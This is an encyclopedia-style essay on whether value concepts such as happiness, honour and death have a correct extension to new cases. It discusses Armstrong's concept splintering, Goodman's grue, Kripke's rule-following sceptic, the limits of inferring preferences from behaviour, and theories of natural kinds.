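# Whether human value concepts have a correct extension to new kinds of cases

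## What does it mean for a value concept to splinter?

Value concepts, such as happiness, honour, consent and death, are concepts people use to say what matters. People learn them from cases in which many features (properties someone might use to describe a situation) occur together. Happy people, for example, have mostly had friends, smiled, and remembered the day before. Technology and social change can separate such features. A concept splinters when rules for applying it that agreed on every old case give different answers on new ones. In philosophy, a concept's extension is the set of things it applies to; carrying the concept to new cases is extrapolation. Whether a splintered value concept has a correct extension that people could discover is a question for ethics and the philosophy of language. It is also a practical question in AI research, because software that pursues "happiness"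 will pursue some version of it in situations that nobody considered when writing the instruction.

Talk of splintering comes from Stuart Armstrong, then a researcher at Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute. In 2020 he gave three examples: honour has splintered, gender is splintering, and happiness probably will. His talk slides, *“Generalised” models*, list three matching convictions (honour is vital, women should have protection, happiness is important) under the heading of morality past, present and future. To show the danger, he imagined three programmers: Homer builds an ancient Greek AI and tells it to increase people's honour, Charles Babbage tells a Victorian one to protect women, and someone today tells a neural network to increase human happiness. Armstrong wanted readers to ask how Homer could best have extended his own concept. Telling Homer to use ours instead would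 not help, because ours will splinter too.

Honour has at various times meant nobility of soul, personal integrity, reputation, the privileges of birth, chastity and a readiness for vengeance. Armstrong supposed that most people in an honour culture would have felt strongly that the word named one thing, perhaps even a concrete object. A modern reader sees several loosely connected ideas. One could try to unify them by defining honour as behaving the way one's society implicitly expects, but then what counts as honourable would vary with time and place.

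For gender, he looked at the English middle class before 1870. If you knew that someone there wore dresses in public, you could predict that she could not vote, could not own property once she married, would run a household and had to guard her virginity. By the 1960s, people in Britain could still sort each other roughly into two genders, but they could infer much less from it. This happened because the correlations weakened one after another, without any strange new case arising.

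The concept of happiness still seems fairly unified. People asked to picture a happy person will picture someone with friends, good health, interesting thoughts, some freedom of action and a place in a community. Without thinking about it, they will also picture a carbon-based creature with a personality, a sense of identity and a continuous stream of experience. Armstrong was confident that being carbon-based does not matter, but he said there is no answer to whether someone with no continuity of experience would be happy. As the world grows more bizarre, he argued, people will choose whether to assign each feature to "happiness" or to some other concept, because there is no well-defined problem for them to solve. He also held that some answers are clearly better than others. For example, statues of happy people and written stories about very happy people should not count.

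Those two claims are in tension. If extending the concept of happiness is a choice, we need to explain why nobody may extend it to statues. Part of the explanation is simply that statues have been around for a long time and nobody has ever thought one was happy, so a rule that includes them contradicts judgments people have already made. People have made no such judgments about the being without continuity of experience.

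*Concept Extrapolation*, a short primer by Franklin, Gorman and colleagues (2023), including Armstrong, gives a plainer case. By their account, death before the twentieth century meant that the heart had stopped. This was easy to check, and the other features of death, such as permanent unresponsiveness and the decay of the brain, accompanied it. Then surgeons learned to stop a patient's heart and have the patient up the next day. A police AI with the old concept would arrest heart transplant surgeons. Doctors now generally use "death" to mean brain death and "clinical death" for the old definition. If doctors learn to rebuild brains, the definition will have to change again. Franklin and colleagues conclude that every human concept outside mathematics refers to a collection of correlated features and can therefore splinter. They assert this more than they argue for it, and it is easier to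 believe of honour and happiness than of gold, which a chemist might consider an exception.

A concept can splinter without producing several competing versions. In a 2022 interview on AXRP, a podcast about AI safety research (episode 18), Armstrong placed the cases on a continuum. At one end is the question of whether a car in a new colour is still a car, which has one trivial answer. At the other end are changes in people's whole picture of what exists. Inertial mass and energy made sense in Newton's universe but had to be reworked after relativity, and Armstrong thought physicists had no real freedom in how to rework them. Temperature, by contrast, has at least two successor concepts, the physicist's quantity (the derivative of energy with respect to entropy) and the felt heat and cold that neuroscience studies.

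### The formalism

Armstrong's formalism makes the idea exact enough to calculate with. It describes a model of the world by three things:

M = {F, E, Q}

F is the set of features. E is the set of environments, the combinations of feature values for which the model is supposed to hold. Q is a probability distribution that gives the chance of some facts about an environment given others. In a simple model of gases, F contains pressure, volume, temperature and amount of substance, E contains ordinary conditions in rooms and tubes, and Q is the ideal gas law.

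A second model M* = {F*, E*, Q*} refines M if it covers every environment that M covered and predicts at least as well there, judged by some mix of accuracy and simplicity. Armstrong defines "covers" using a map q from new environments to the old ones they correspond to. Usually q just drops the added detail. For example, a better model of gases adds the volume that a mole of the molecules takes up, which differs from gas to gas. A litre of nitrogen and a litre of oxygen at the same temperature and pressure are then two environments in E*, and q sends both to the single "litre of gas" in E. Every environment in E has at least one counterpart in E*, but E* may also contain environments that correspond to nothing in E, and q is undefined on those.

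Now add a value. Let R be a reward function, a rule that assigns each old environment a number for how much of the valued thing it contains. (For a yes-or-no concept the numbers are 1 and 0.) A refactoring of R is a reward function R* on the new model with

R*(e*) = R(q(e*))

for every new environment e* that has an old counterpart. In words, wherever the old concept gave a verdict, the new rule gives the same one. A refactoring is thus a candidate extension: a rule for applying the concept that agrees with the accepted verdicts on old cases. The equation puts no constraint on environments without an old counterpart, and that is where refactorings can part company. A refinement splinters R when at least two simple refactorings disagree in the new environments by more than some tolerance.

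Armstrong's example borrows two kinds of object from the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky. Rubes are red smooth cubes that stay dark at night, and bleggs are blue furred eggs that glow. Suppose people value rubes, and the old world contains 1,000,000 of them along with any number of bleggs. Then one new object appears, a red furred cube that does not glow.

| Rule | Old world | New world |
|---|---|---|
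| Count red things | 1,000,000 | 1,000,001 |
| Count smooth things | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Half the red count plus half the smooth count | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000.5 |
| Twice the red count minus the smooth count | 1,000,000 | 1,000,002 |

All four rules agreed on every earlier world, however many rubes it held, but no two of them agree now. Infinitely many other rules also fit the earlier worlds, including any weighted sum of the counts of red, smooth, cubic and dark things whose weights α, β, γ and δ add up to 1. A rube has all four features and contributes 1, while a blegg has none and contributes 0, so the total in any earlier world is the number of rubes. The furred cube lacks only smoothness, so it contributes α + γ + δ, which equals 1 − β. The old cases don't determine β, which can even be negative, so the new object could have any value.

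A disagreement of one in a million can grow, depending on what somebody goes on to build. An agent that maximises the red count could fill the factory with red furred cubes, which would be worth nothing by the smooth count.

Adding detail doesn't always splinter a concept. Suppose someone finds that some rubes are reddish-purple and some bleggs bluish-purple. The colour feature now has four values instead of two, but as long as every reddish thing is still a smooth dark cube, the rules still give the same answers and the concept holds. Two observers can also share a concept while using entirely different features. If one sorts by colour and texture and the other by shape and glow, they agree until they meet an object like the furred cube.

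The order in which the world and its description change also matters. Suppose people describe objects by colour alone, at a time when all the red things happen to be cubes. If colour and shape then start to vary freely while the description still mentions only colour, the old rule carries over as "count red things", and it stays that way when someone later adds shape to the description. If both changes happen in a single step, "count red things" and "count cubes" are equally good extensions of the old rule. Armstrong advised comparing each new model directly with the world in which people gave the original verdicts, because a series of natural steps can otherwise settle how a concept extends without anyone noticing that there was a choice.

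Armstrong requires the rule to be simple because strange rules can also satisfy the equation, such as one that counts red things except for one particular cube. He admitted that his definition relies on loose terms, and that one should probably speak of degrees of splintering. Simplicity also depends on vocabulary. For example, it matters a great deal whether a new feature is temperature or the distance from normal temperature.

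The number of candidates one sees also depends on which features one considers important. On AXRP, Armstrong described a test in which every smiling face carried the word "happy" and every unsmiling one the word "sad". When a face and its word no longer match, an AI system can follow either one. He said that seeing only two options is "a human judgment of what features are important". He illustrated this with pictures that show either a zero above a zero or a one above a one. People see two features, the top digit and the bottom digit, but the upper left curve of one zero would separate the pictures just as well, and so would hundreds of other fragments. Which candidates matter depends on the later pictures: the two obvious ones matter if a zero appears above a one, and others matter if the left half of one digit is joined to the right half of another.

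Armstrong said in that interview that he had built the formalism to make sure any change of world-model, however weird, could fit into one framework, and that he did not know whether it was useful except as a thinking tool. It shows where candidates disagree, but it gives no reason to prefer one simple candidate to another, and Armstrong did not claim that it did.

### Unstated and underdefined preferences

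An AI system that encounters a splintered concept can ask people what they meant. How much this helps depends on what people have in mind to report. Armstrong drew a distinction on this point that the formalism leaves out.

Sometimes people have a preference without expressing it in enough detail. A robot meant to put one Lego block on top of another flips the block over instead, and anyone watching can see that this was not the task. Someone who asks a genie to get his mother out of a burning house wants her alive, though he did not say so. In such cases the preference existed before anyone asked about it, so more examples, corrections and answers will bring the system closer to it.

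In other cases the preference itself is underdefined. Armstrong used the example of a Croatian, communist, Yugoslav nationalist in the 1980s. This man had a single political identity that was clear to him, but in the 1990s its parts came into conflict, and loyalty to one could mean betraying another. If an interviewer had pressed him to rank them in 1985, he might well have given a ranking. But he would have been making up his mind on the spot, and the interviewer would have recorded a new commitment as if it were an old one. Armstrong called these "strong underdefined preferences". How strongly people care about something is no evidence that their preferences cover cases in which its parts conflict.

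More feedback solves the problem only when a preference exists but hasn't been stated. In that case, each answer rules out candidates that were already wrong, and a different set of sensible questions should lead to the same result. When the preference is underdefined, answers also rule out candidates, so the process looks just as successful from outside, but different wording or a different order of questions could have ruled out different ones. Armstrong told AXRP that people's instincts about equality are like this, because the way you present a story can make almost any conduct seem to be what fairness requires. He offered no data for that, and it is surely too strong as a claim about every story. But if it holds for even a good share of them, collecting more reactions will show more precisely how people respond to the questioner's way of telling those stories, not what they already preferred.

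A single concept can contain both unstated preferences and undefined ones. Someone who asks for more happiness and gets statues had an unstated preference against statues. In Armstrong's view, the same person has no preference yet about happy beings without continuity of experience, so resolving that ambiguity will take something other than asking again. Another of his examples is how many human lives the Mona Lisa is worth. He thinks the number is undefined for people who have never worked it out, and that several answers are open to them. Most of those answers, though, do not lead to a world without art or a world without people.

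### What "correct" could mean

People may mean different things by the correct extension of a concept. One is that a fact settles how the concept applies, whatever anyone decides. A being without continuity of experience would then either be happy or not, and all of humanity could agree on the wrong answer. Splintering shows that people's past verdicts fit several rules. That is no argument against such a fact, because many undiscovered facts are compatible with everything people have said so far. Underdefined preferences don't refute it either, because a question can have an answer even if a person has no view on it. Armstrong's conclusion that the question about happiness has no answer therefore needs a further premise, that nothing beyond people's verdicts and preferences could settle it.

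Armstrong accepted something close to that premise. He said on AXRP that there is no "true essence of human value" to reach. In philosophical terms, he took the case to be indeterminate, meaning that no fact, known or unknown, settles whether the concept applies. Defenders of moral realism, the view that some moral claims are true independently of what anyone thinks or chooses, would reject the premise for at least some value concepts. Realists hope to discover a moral system and their opponents hope to construct one. In 2020, Armstrong gave both camps the practical reply that neither has a system, or a method for finding one, that a machine could run.

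"Correct" can also mean the output of a specified procedure for extending a concept. The procedure might be to choose the simplest candidate, the one a panel would agree on after a year of study, or the one that preserves, in the phrase of Franklin and colleagues, "as much of its meaning as possible". An answer can then be wrong because someone applied the procedure badly, and two people who accept the same procedure can settle a dispute by running it. They cannot settle which procedure to use in the same way. Armstrong listed several on the AXRP podcast. One could rely heavily on human feedback, or idealise that feedback in ways that people themselves would recognise as an improvement. One could also extrapolate people's everyday values first and then fit them to their meta-preferences (preferences about their own preferences), or start with the meta-preferences. He did not know which of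 these would work, and nothing guarantees that they would agree. He also pointed out that people must use their values to judge whether an extrapolation has gone well, and those values have to be extrapolated too.

In the least demanding sense, an extension is correct if it is permissible and somebody has selected it. Armstrong's account of legal equality comes close to this. People have conflicting feelings about fairness, and societies distilled them into the rule that everyone is equal before the law, which leaves many of those feelings aside and allows a good deal of inequality. Armstrong thought that if people discarded the rule and built a new one from the same feelings, they might end up with something not very close to it. That possibility does not make legal equality a mistake, because on this reading a mistake would be selecting something outside the permissible range, as with the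 statues. Within that range, further inquiry into the concept would not help, and the remaining question is who does the selecting and by what right.

Writers easily slip from one of these meanings to another. Franklin and colleagues define extrapolation by how much meaning it preserves, which suggests a procedure, but in their conclusion they describe it as inferring "the true underlying reward function" from limited data, which suggests a fact. Three years earlier, Armstrong, one of the four authors, had called the extension of happiness a choice. A remark in his interview could reconcile these statements. He said that once extrapolation is over, one can work backwards from the final values as though they had been the real ones all along, and call human feedback reliable if it pointed towards them. But "true" then means only that the process ended at those values, and anyone who had completed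 a different process could call its result true as well.

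## Do the cases people have already judged settle the new ones?

The way people have used the word "happy" so far may settle whether a being without continuity of experience can be happy, even if nobody has worked out the answer yet. They have called many people happy, they have never called a statue happy, and they have corrected children who got the word wrong. But two arguments, one by Nelson Goodman and one that Saul Kripke found in Ludwig Wittgenstein, seem to show that past use never commits anyone to anything about a new case. Goodman's example was the colour of emeralds and Kripke's was addition, so if the arguments work, they apply to every concept, including happiness.

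### Grue

Goodman asked when old cases support a conclusion about new ones. If one piece of copper conducts electricity, that is some evidence that all copper does. But if one man in a room is a third son, that is no evidence that the other men there are too. The two inferences have the same form, so their form can't explain why only the first is any good.

Goodman invented the word "grue" to show how deep the difficulty goes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Nelson Goodman* explains it using a future time t. An object is grue if someone examines it before t and it is green, or if nobody examines it before t and it is blue. If a gemologist has examined many emeralds before t and found them all green, they are all grue as well. Her observations therefore support "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" equally well. But an emerald that nobody examines until after t will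 be green if the first hypothesis is true and blue if the second is. She could define any number of similar words, each leading to a different prediction.

Goodman argued that we can't rule out "grue" just because its definition mentions a date. He added a second word, "bleen", for things that are blue if someone examines them before t and green otherwise. A person who grew up speaking of grue and bleen would have to define "green" as "grue if someone examines it before t, and bleen otherwise", so to that person "green" is the word whose definition mentions a date. Each pair of words can be defined from the other in the same way, so nothing in their grammar or logic shows which pair to start from.

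Goodman's own solution was to favor the better entrenched word, meaning the one people have used more in past predictions. They have made a great many predictions using "green" and hardly any using "grue", so "green" is favored. This describes how people choose between hypotheses without showing that they choose well, and Goodman thought it a mistake to ask for more than such a description. Howard Kahane argued in *Nelson Goodman's Entrenchment Theory* (online 2022) that entrenchment fails even as an answer to Goodman's own riddle.

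A further problem with value concepts is that entrenchment can support a rule people later have good reason to drop, as when doctors gave up the stopped heart as their test of death.

The contrast between copper and third sons fits happiness fairly well. Every happy person so far has been carbon-based, and nearly every one has had a continuous stream of experience. Armstrong treats the first regularity as an accident, like the third son in the room, and leaves open whether the second is one too. Past cases of happy people support both regularities about equally well, so any justification for treating the two differently has to come from something other than those cases.

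### Plus and quus

Kripke's *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982) presents an argument against the view that what a person means by a word is already settled, which she might still believe after accepting the point about emeralds. Kripke didn't endorse the argument, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Rule-Following and Intentionality* point out. He was setting out a problem that had struck him when he read Wittgenstein.

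Suppose you have never added a number as large as 57. Someone asks you for 68 + 57 and you answer 125. A sceptic says you should have answered 5 if you wanted to use "plus" as you always have. He claims that in the past you meant *quus* by "plus", a function that gives the ordinary sum when both numbers are below 57 and gives 5 in every other case.

| Question | Plus | Quus |
|---|---|---|
| 2 and 2 | 4 | 4 |
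| 55 and 55 | 110 | 110 |
| 56 and 56 | 112 | 112 |
| 57 and 1 | 58 | 5 |
| 68 and 57 | 125 | 5 |

Every sum you have ever done belongs with the first three rows, where the columns agree. Kripke called the sceptic's suggestion "absolutely wild", but if it is false, some fact about you must make it false, and the sceptic asks you to name that fact. The sceptic lets you have a perfect memory and complete knowledge of your own mind and behaviour (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Rule-Following and Intentionality*, 2022). So he is asking what made it true that you meant plus, not how you can be certain that you did.

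If you say that you learned a general rule for addition and never relied on a list of examples, the sceptic can reinterpret the rule. Suppose the rule for adding x and y is to count out x marbles, count out y marbles, push the heaps together and count them all. The sceptic replies that by "count" you always meant *quount*, which gives the same result as counting unless one of the two heaps had 57 marbles or more. If you explain "count" by a further rule, he will reinterpret that one as well.

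In the vocabulary of splintering, quus is a candidate extension of "plus" because it agrees with every verdict that anyone has accepted. The concept of happiness has similar candidates. People have so far refused to call statues happy, but they have judged only statues that already existed. A rule can agree with all those judgments and still count every statue finished after next year as happy. Armstrong thought that the answer about statues is clear and the answer about beings without continuity of experience is open. If the sceptic is right that past verdicts settle nothing about new cases, both are equally open. To preserve Armstrong's distinction, we need a reply to the sceptic that works for statues without also settling every other case.

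### Replies to the sceptic

The reply philosophers have discussed most appeals to dispositions, or how a person would respond if asked. A glass is fragile even if nobody ever drops it, and in the same way you were disposed to answer 125 before anyone asked the question. Perhaps to mean plus is just to be disposed to give the sum.

The first of Kripke's three objections is that our dispositions are finite. Some numbers are so long that you would die before reaching the end of them, so you have no disposition to add them, and the sceptic can redefine quus so that it differs from plus only for those numbers. Simon Blackburn answered that even a glass has unlimited dispositions. A glass on your table is disposed to break on Alpha Centauri, though it would decay long before anyone got it there. Paul Boghossian thought the comparison fails, because the glass could be on Alpha Centauri and still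 be the same kind of glass, whereas a person might need a brain the size of the universe to add such numbers. Such a brain would also let her beat Magnus Carlsen at chess, but nobody infers from this that she has the potential to become world champion.

The second objection is about mistakes. Suppose Smith always forgets to carry, and so answers 28 when someone asks for 19 + 19. We want to say that Smith means plus and gets it wrong. But if his tendencies to answer determine what he means, then he means some other function and gets it right every time. One could count only the answers that people give in normal conditions, such as when sober and rested. The Stanford Encyclopedia entry discusses a careful version of this by Jared Warren and finds the same problem. Even a clear-headed person who reliably gives the sum might mean a different function and be reliably mistaken, and it is hard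 to rule this out without assuming that she means plus.

The third objection is that dispositions are facts about what a person *will* say, whereas the sceptic had asked what she *should* say. If you meant plus, you ought to answer 125, even if you are too tired to manage it. But your tendency to answer 125 doesn't seem to imply anything about what you ought to answer. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kripke's Wittgenstein*, Kripke held that almost all the objections to dispositions reduce to this one.

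It matters even more for value concepts. Suppose we could find out what everyone in an honour culture would have said about a man whose impersonator disgraces him online. We would have an excellent description of those people. But any of them could have wondered, before answering, whether the answer that came to mind was right, and our description would not have helped them decide.

Some philosophers think the gap between "will" and "should" is smaller than it looks. Paul Horwich argued that plain facts have consequences for what people ought to do once we add a general norm that everybody accepts. Given that people ought to believe what is true, the fact that 68 + 57 is 125 implies that they ought to believe it. In the same way, facts about how a community uses a word could imply how a speaker should use it. Hannah Ginsborg argued instead, in *Primitive Normativity and Skepticism about Rules*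 (2011), that the relevant dispositions already contain an "ought" more basic than any rule. Others deny that meaning tells anyone what to do. Horwich's reply works best in arithmetic, where the community uses the word in one way. It is weaker where people have not yet applied a word to the new case, or already differ in how they apply it.

The same limit affects the answer that Kripke attributed to Wittgenstein. On this view, no fact about you makes you mean plus, and no such fact is needed. Other people are justified in saying that you mean plus as long as your answers agree with theirs often enough. If a customer hands a grocer a slip reading "five red apples", the grocer counts out five, and this keeps working, they have all the justification they need for saying that they both mean five by "five". Someone alone on an island since birth has nobody to disagree with him, so for him there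 is no difference between being right and seeming right.

Blackburn objected that a whole community is in the islander's position. Its members have given finitely many answers, which fit some version of quus as well as they fit plus, and whatever seems right to all of them is right, since nobody else is there to correct them. That may be tolerable for sums, but for honour it would mean that a society whose members all agreed that honour required a killing could not have been mistaken.

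Potter (2010) argues in *Reflective Equilibrium* that arithmetic and ethics differ in what happens once we have no more reasons to give. In both, we eventually just accept that one way of going on is correct. With sums, everybody then goes on in the same way. In some moral disagreements, people who face the same situation and have the same rational commitments go on differently, and no method is available to settle the matter. This explains well why quus has caused no practical problems in everyday arithmetic, while hospitals have struggled with the definition of death. It also offers a way to distinguish statues from beings without continuity of experience, because everyone judges statues alike, but the verdict on statues then rests on our agreement.

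Another reply, that plus is the simpler rule, doesn't seem to explain how you knew what you meant, because you knew it without surveying your old sums and looking for their simplest explanation. A speaker of the grue language would also disagree with us about what is simple. David Lewis tried to answer this second objection by holding that some properties are more natural than others whatever language people speak. Even if he was right about quus, simplicity can only remove the bizarre candidates, which Armstrong's definition of splintering had already excluded. The candidates that definition left, "count red things" and "count smooth things", are equally simple.

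Other philosophers decline to explain meaning in terms of anything else. Crispin Wright's example is a landowner who intends to prosecute anyone who trespasses. The intention covers endless people and occasions the landowner has never thought of, and Wright saw nothing mysterious in this, since that is what having a general intention is like. Meaning addition by "plus" could be general in the same way. The landowner's intention does seem to cover a man who climbs the fence next Tuesday, but it is less clear that it already covers a camera drone hovering forty metres above the lawn.

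### Reading values off behaviour

We can say that Smith means plus but forgets to carry, or that he computes some other function without error, and his answers fit both descriptions. In AI research, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) showed in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that the same ambiguity affects any attempt to work out what people value from what they do.

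They were writing about inverse reinforcement learning, in which a program watches someone act and infers a reward function that would explain the actions. Behaviour, in their model, has two hidden ingredients. The reward function R represents what the person wants. The planner p is everything that turns wants into actions, including skill, bias and forgetfulness. If π is the person's policy, meaning what she does in each situation, then

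p(R) = π

The program can observe the policy π, but it has to infer both the planner p and the reward function R. Any reward function will fit, because there is always a planner that ignores the reward and produces π.

Take a woman who buys coffee every morning. She may like coffee and be competent at getting it. She may want nothing whatever and buy coffee as a reflex. She may want only to do, at each moment, exactly the thing she does. Or she may hate coffee and be so perverse that she always does the opposite of what would satisfy her. To state the last possibility exactly, Armstrong and Mindermann defined the negative of a planner as the planner that treats any reward the way p treats its negative, so that −p(R) = p(−R). It follows that

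(−p)(−R) = p(R) = π

If p perfectly maximises whatever reward function it is given, −p perfectly minimises it. A perfect maximiser of R and a perfect minimiser of −R therefore do the same thing in every situation, although the first gets as much of its reward as possible and the second as little.

Watching the person for longer would not help. Armstrong and Mindermann assumed that the program already knows her whole policy, including what she would do in every new case. That removes the source of the grue problem, which is that the record stops before the new cases begin, but it still doesn't separate her values from her errors. The program could therefore serve her badly. Whatever it decides to do on her behalf, some reward function that fits her behaviour makes that decision at least half as bad as the worst possible one.

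Simplicity does little to rule out the absurd pairs, even though a woman who hates coffee and always acts against her own wishes sounds far-fetched. Armstrong and Mindermann measured the simplicity of a planner and reward pair by the length of the shortest computer program that produces a description of it. The planner and reward together must yield the policy, so no pair can be much shorter than the policy itself, and the absurd pairs come very close to that minimum. "Wants nothing and does π" is the policy with a few words in front of it, and the perverse pair is only two minus signs longer than the sensible one.

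A pair that matches human judgment has to contain a great deal of extra information about how far each action falls short of what the person wanted. In anchoring experiments, for example, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seems to have been stronger for chocolate than for wine. A pair that describes these people sensibly has to specify the size of each distortion, while absurd pairs can omit this information. A preference for the simplest pair will therefore tend to favour absurd ones.

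Armstrong and Mindermann proved that in any programming language that can express a few basic operations briefly, the absurd pairs are among the shortest, and the reversed pair is about as long as the original. They only conjectured that the sensible pair is longer than the absurd ones, and supported this with qualitative arguments. They also admitted that someone could design a language in which the sensible pair is the shortest, so, as with grue, which pair is simplest depends on the vocabulary one starts with.

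To get further, a program needs what they called normative assumptions, about the planner or the reward, that no amount of observation could supply. A common one is that people choose roughly what is best for them, with random slips. That rules out the perverse coffee drinker, but it also makes a person's repeated mistakes look like preferences.

Another approach is to look at how a person reaches her decisions. In one example, Alice holds a full house at poker and calls Bob's bet. Perhaps she wants his money and has worked out from the cards that she will probably win. Or perhaps she wants to flatter him by losing, and has inferred from his confident play that his hand is better. The two goals are opposites in this hand, but either would lead her to call. If we could see that her decision depended on an estimate of her chances based on the cards, we would conclude that she wanted the money.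 But we would first have to know that this part of her thinking is such an estimate, and Kripke's sceptic would ask what makes it one.

People judge each other's wants and failings every day and often agree, so they must already share assumptions of this kind. Armstrong and Mindermann took that as grounds for hope, but their evidence on how widely people share these assumptions is mixed. Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways. People also disagreed about which choice was rational in a well-known puzzle about gambles, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument. The paper's terms also shift. Its abstract contrasts absurd decompositions with the "true" one, but its later argument defines a reasonable decomposition as one compatible with human judgments about rationality. If those judgments differ, more than one decomposition can be reasonable,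 and calling one of them true requires an argument that the paper doesn't give.

### Do value concepts follow a pattern at all?

The candidate rules so far have been stated in terms of ordinary features, such as redness or a stopped heart. In *Non-Cognitivism and Rule-Following* (1981), John McDowell doubted that value concepts have to follow any such rule. For example, a slap can be cruel, and so can a long silence or an expensive present. Someone who understands cruelty sees what these have in common, but it may be impossible to state it without using evaluative words. Philosophers call a concept shapeless when this is impossible. *Shapelessness and predication supervenience* (2013) describes a moral concept as shapeless if the actions that fall under it have no natural commonality. If cruelty is shapeless, an outsider who had memorised every past example of it but didn't share the concern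 behind the word might have no idea how to apply it to new cases.

Jackson, Pettit and Smith (2000) disagreed in *Ethical Particularism and Patterns*, pointing out how closely moral verdicts follow descriptive information. If you hear that someone broke a promise, you think it was wrong. You change your mind when you learn that breaking it saved a life, then change it back when you learn that many more people died as a result.

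Their main argument starts from the fact that everyone learns words like "right" from a limited number of examples and then applies them to new cases. If the examples had nothing in common, learners would have nothing to pick up, and their next use of the word would be a guess. People don't guess, so there must be a pattern in the descriptive facts, even if it is too complicated for anyone to write down. They added that a word applies to things because of how those things are, so it can't apply to one thing and not another unless the two differ descriptively.

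A defender of McDowell can answer that the examples have cruelty in common, and that learners pick this up because they already share much of human feeling. Jackson, Pettit and Smith can reply that a child detects cruelty only through what she sees and hears, so something in what she sees and hears must be guiding her. The stakes are also disputed. Roberts (2011), in *Shapelessness and the Thick*, argued that anyone who thinks concepts like cruelty can't be split into a description plus an evaluation must accept both shapelessness and a radical particularism, on which no finite set of principles would capture what is right. Väyrynen, in *Shapelessness in Context*, thought that more general factors, not specific to evaluation, can explain why descriptions seem unable to capture what value words apply to.

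The learning argument shows that people have learned some pattern, but it doesn't pick out a single extension for a new case. Someone who learned "rube" from red smooth cubes has learned a pattern too, and nobody can tell whether it was the colour or the texture until a red furred cube turns up. Even if McDowell is right, it doesn't follow that people are free to choose the extension. He was arguing against the view that moral judgments merely express attitudes, and he thought that someone with the right sensibility could get a new case right. Shapelessness would instead rule out writing the correct extension down as a rule about features and giving it to a person or machine that doesn't share the concern.

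### Birds, aeroplanes and later use

In *Verifiability* (1945), Friedrich Waismann made a more moderate claim than Kripke's sceptic. He said that most of our empirical concepts have open texture, meaning that we define them well enough for the cases we expect, but no definition covers every case that could arise. In one of his examples, chemists find a substance that passes every test for gold but gives off a new kind of radiation. The existing definition would not settle whether to call it gold. Waismann distinguished open texture from vagueness. "Heap" is vague because people hesitate to apply it even to ordinary piles of sand, but they would hesitate over "gold" only if something unforeseen happened.

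Open texture describes splintering better than quus does, because ordinary cases stay settled and doubt begins where people had no occasion to think ahead. Open texture also casts some doubt on gold as an exception to the claim by Franklin and colleagues that every concept outside mathematics can splinter. A chemist could reply, though, that the number of protons settles whether something is gold, and that the radiation is just a new fact about gold.

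Mark Wilson's *Predicate Meets Property* (1982) describes what can happen when people reach such a gap. He imagines islanders who have a word for birds and have never seen an aeroplane. If they first see one flying overhead, they call it a bird, but if they first find one lying in the jungle, they don't. Either way, they feel that they are using the word as they always have, and they don't notice that they have made a decision. Yet their language and their past use of it are the same in both versions, which differ only in how the islanders first come across an aeroplane.

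This makes it hard to trust the feeling of having merely applied an old concept, because the islanders would have had that feeling whichever way they went. The same could happen with happiness. People might find it obvious that a being without continuity of experience can be happy if they first met one as a cheerful companion, and obvious that it can't if they first met one as an entry in a software log. In neither case would the sense of obviousness be evidence of which answer their concept required.

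Henry Jackman, in *We Live Forwards but Understand Backwards* (1999), thought the islanders could be right in both versions. On his view, called temporal externalism, what people mean by a word now depends partly on how they and their successors later use it. If the islanders settle on calling aeroplanes birds, their word covered aeroplanes all along, and in the version where they don't, it never did. This fits how people usually talk about their ancestors, as having meant the same thing but known less about it. George Wilson drew a related conclusion from Kripke's sceptic. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia entry, he held that what we mean "gets settled only over the course of time". Critics replied that this may collapse into subjectivism, and that the sceptic can ask the same question about the later use.

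For value concepts, the more pressing problem is timing. On Jackman's view, later usage could make it true that people had the right concept of happiness all along, much as Armstrong said that one could work backwards from the final values once extrapolation is over. But people who have to decide now whether to create a billion beings without continuity of experience can't consult later usage, and their decision will help to shape it. If they create the beings and teach everyone to call them happy, "happy" will turn out to have covered them, and the opposite policy would be vindicated in the same way. A defender could require that later speakers arrive at their usage by continuing the old practice, without pressure or manipulation. Applying that test, however, requires saying what counts as continuing the practice of calling things happy, which was the original question about the new cases.

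## Could the world settle how a value concept extends?

Many words seem to have had a definite extension long before anyone could say what it was. In 1700 people used "water" for the stuff in rivers and rain, which was H2O, though they didn't know its chemistry. Suppose a sailor had found a clear, drinkable liquid with quite different molecules and called it water. On a view that Saul Kripke and Hilary Putnam made popular in the 1970s, he would have been wrong, though nobody alive could have corrected him. The nature of water would have made him wrong, whatever people said before or afterward. If "happiness" works like "water", people could find out whether a being without continuity of experience is happy by learning more about what happiness is.

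The view rests on the causal theory of reference, which holds that someone can name a kind by pointing to a sample of it, without a description that picks out every member. LaPorte, in *Natural Kinds and Conceptual Change*, accepts this theory in outline and illustrates it with *Tyrannosaurus rex*, which Henry Fairfield Osborn named in 1905 as the species of a particular fossil. The fossil was also a dinosaur, an animal and a big thing, so pointing at it would not have shown what he was naming without the word "species".

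Nobody named happiness in this way. If we imagine a first speaker pointing at a cheerful neighbour, we have to choose a word to use in place of "species", and that choice settles much of what we were hoping to discover. If we choose "brain state", nothing without a brain can be happy. Choosing "way for a life to go well" perhaps lets something without a brain be happy, but then we need to know whether a being with no continuity of experience has a life in the relevant sense.

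The causal theory also allows accepted verdicts to be wrong. People used to call whales fish, and on the usual account biologists discovered that this was a mistake. So if happiness is like water, its correct extension might not be any of the candidates, since they all agree with the accepted verdicts.

### Jade

LaPorte thinks the usual account of the whales is wrong. In his view, biologists discovered how whales breathe and breed, and that they descend from land animals, but then decided how to use the word "fish" in light of those facts. Before that, the word was not precise enough for "whales are fish" to be clearly true or clearly false. LaPorte argues that conclusions about the essence of a kind are generally stipulations like this, which people later describe as discoveries.

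His best-known example answers Putnam's Twin Earth thought experiment. Putnam imagined a planet just like ours except that a different compound, XYZ, fills its rivers and taps. He thought a visitor from Earth who called this liquid water would be mistaken, because our word refers to whatever shares the structure of our samples. LaPorte found a real case with the opposite result. As Neil Levy recounts in his 2004 review of *Natural Kinds and Conceptual Change*, Chinese craftsmen had worked for thousands of years with a single mineral, nephrite, when they came across jadeite, which has very similar properties. They knew nephrite well enough to see at once that jadeite was a different stone, but after a period of debate they called it jade too.

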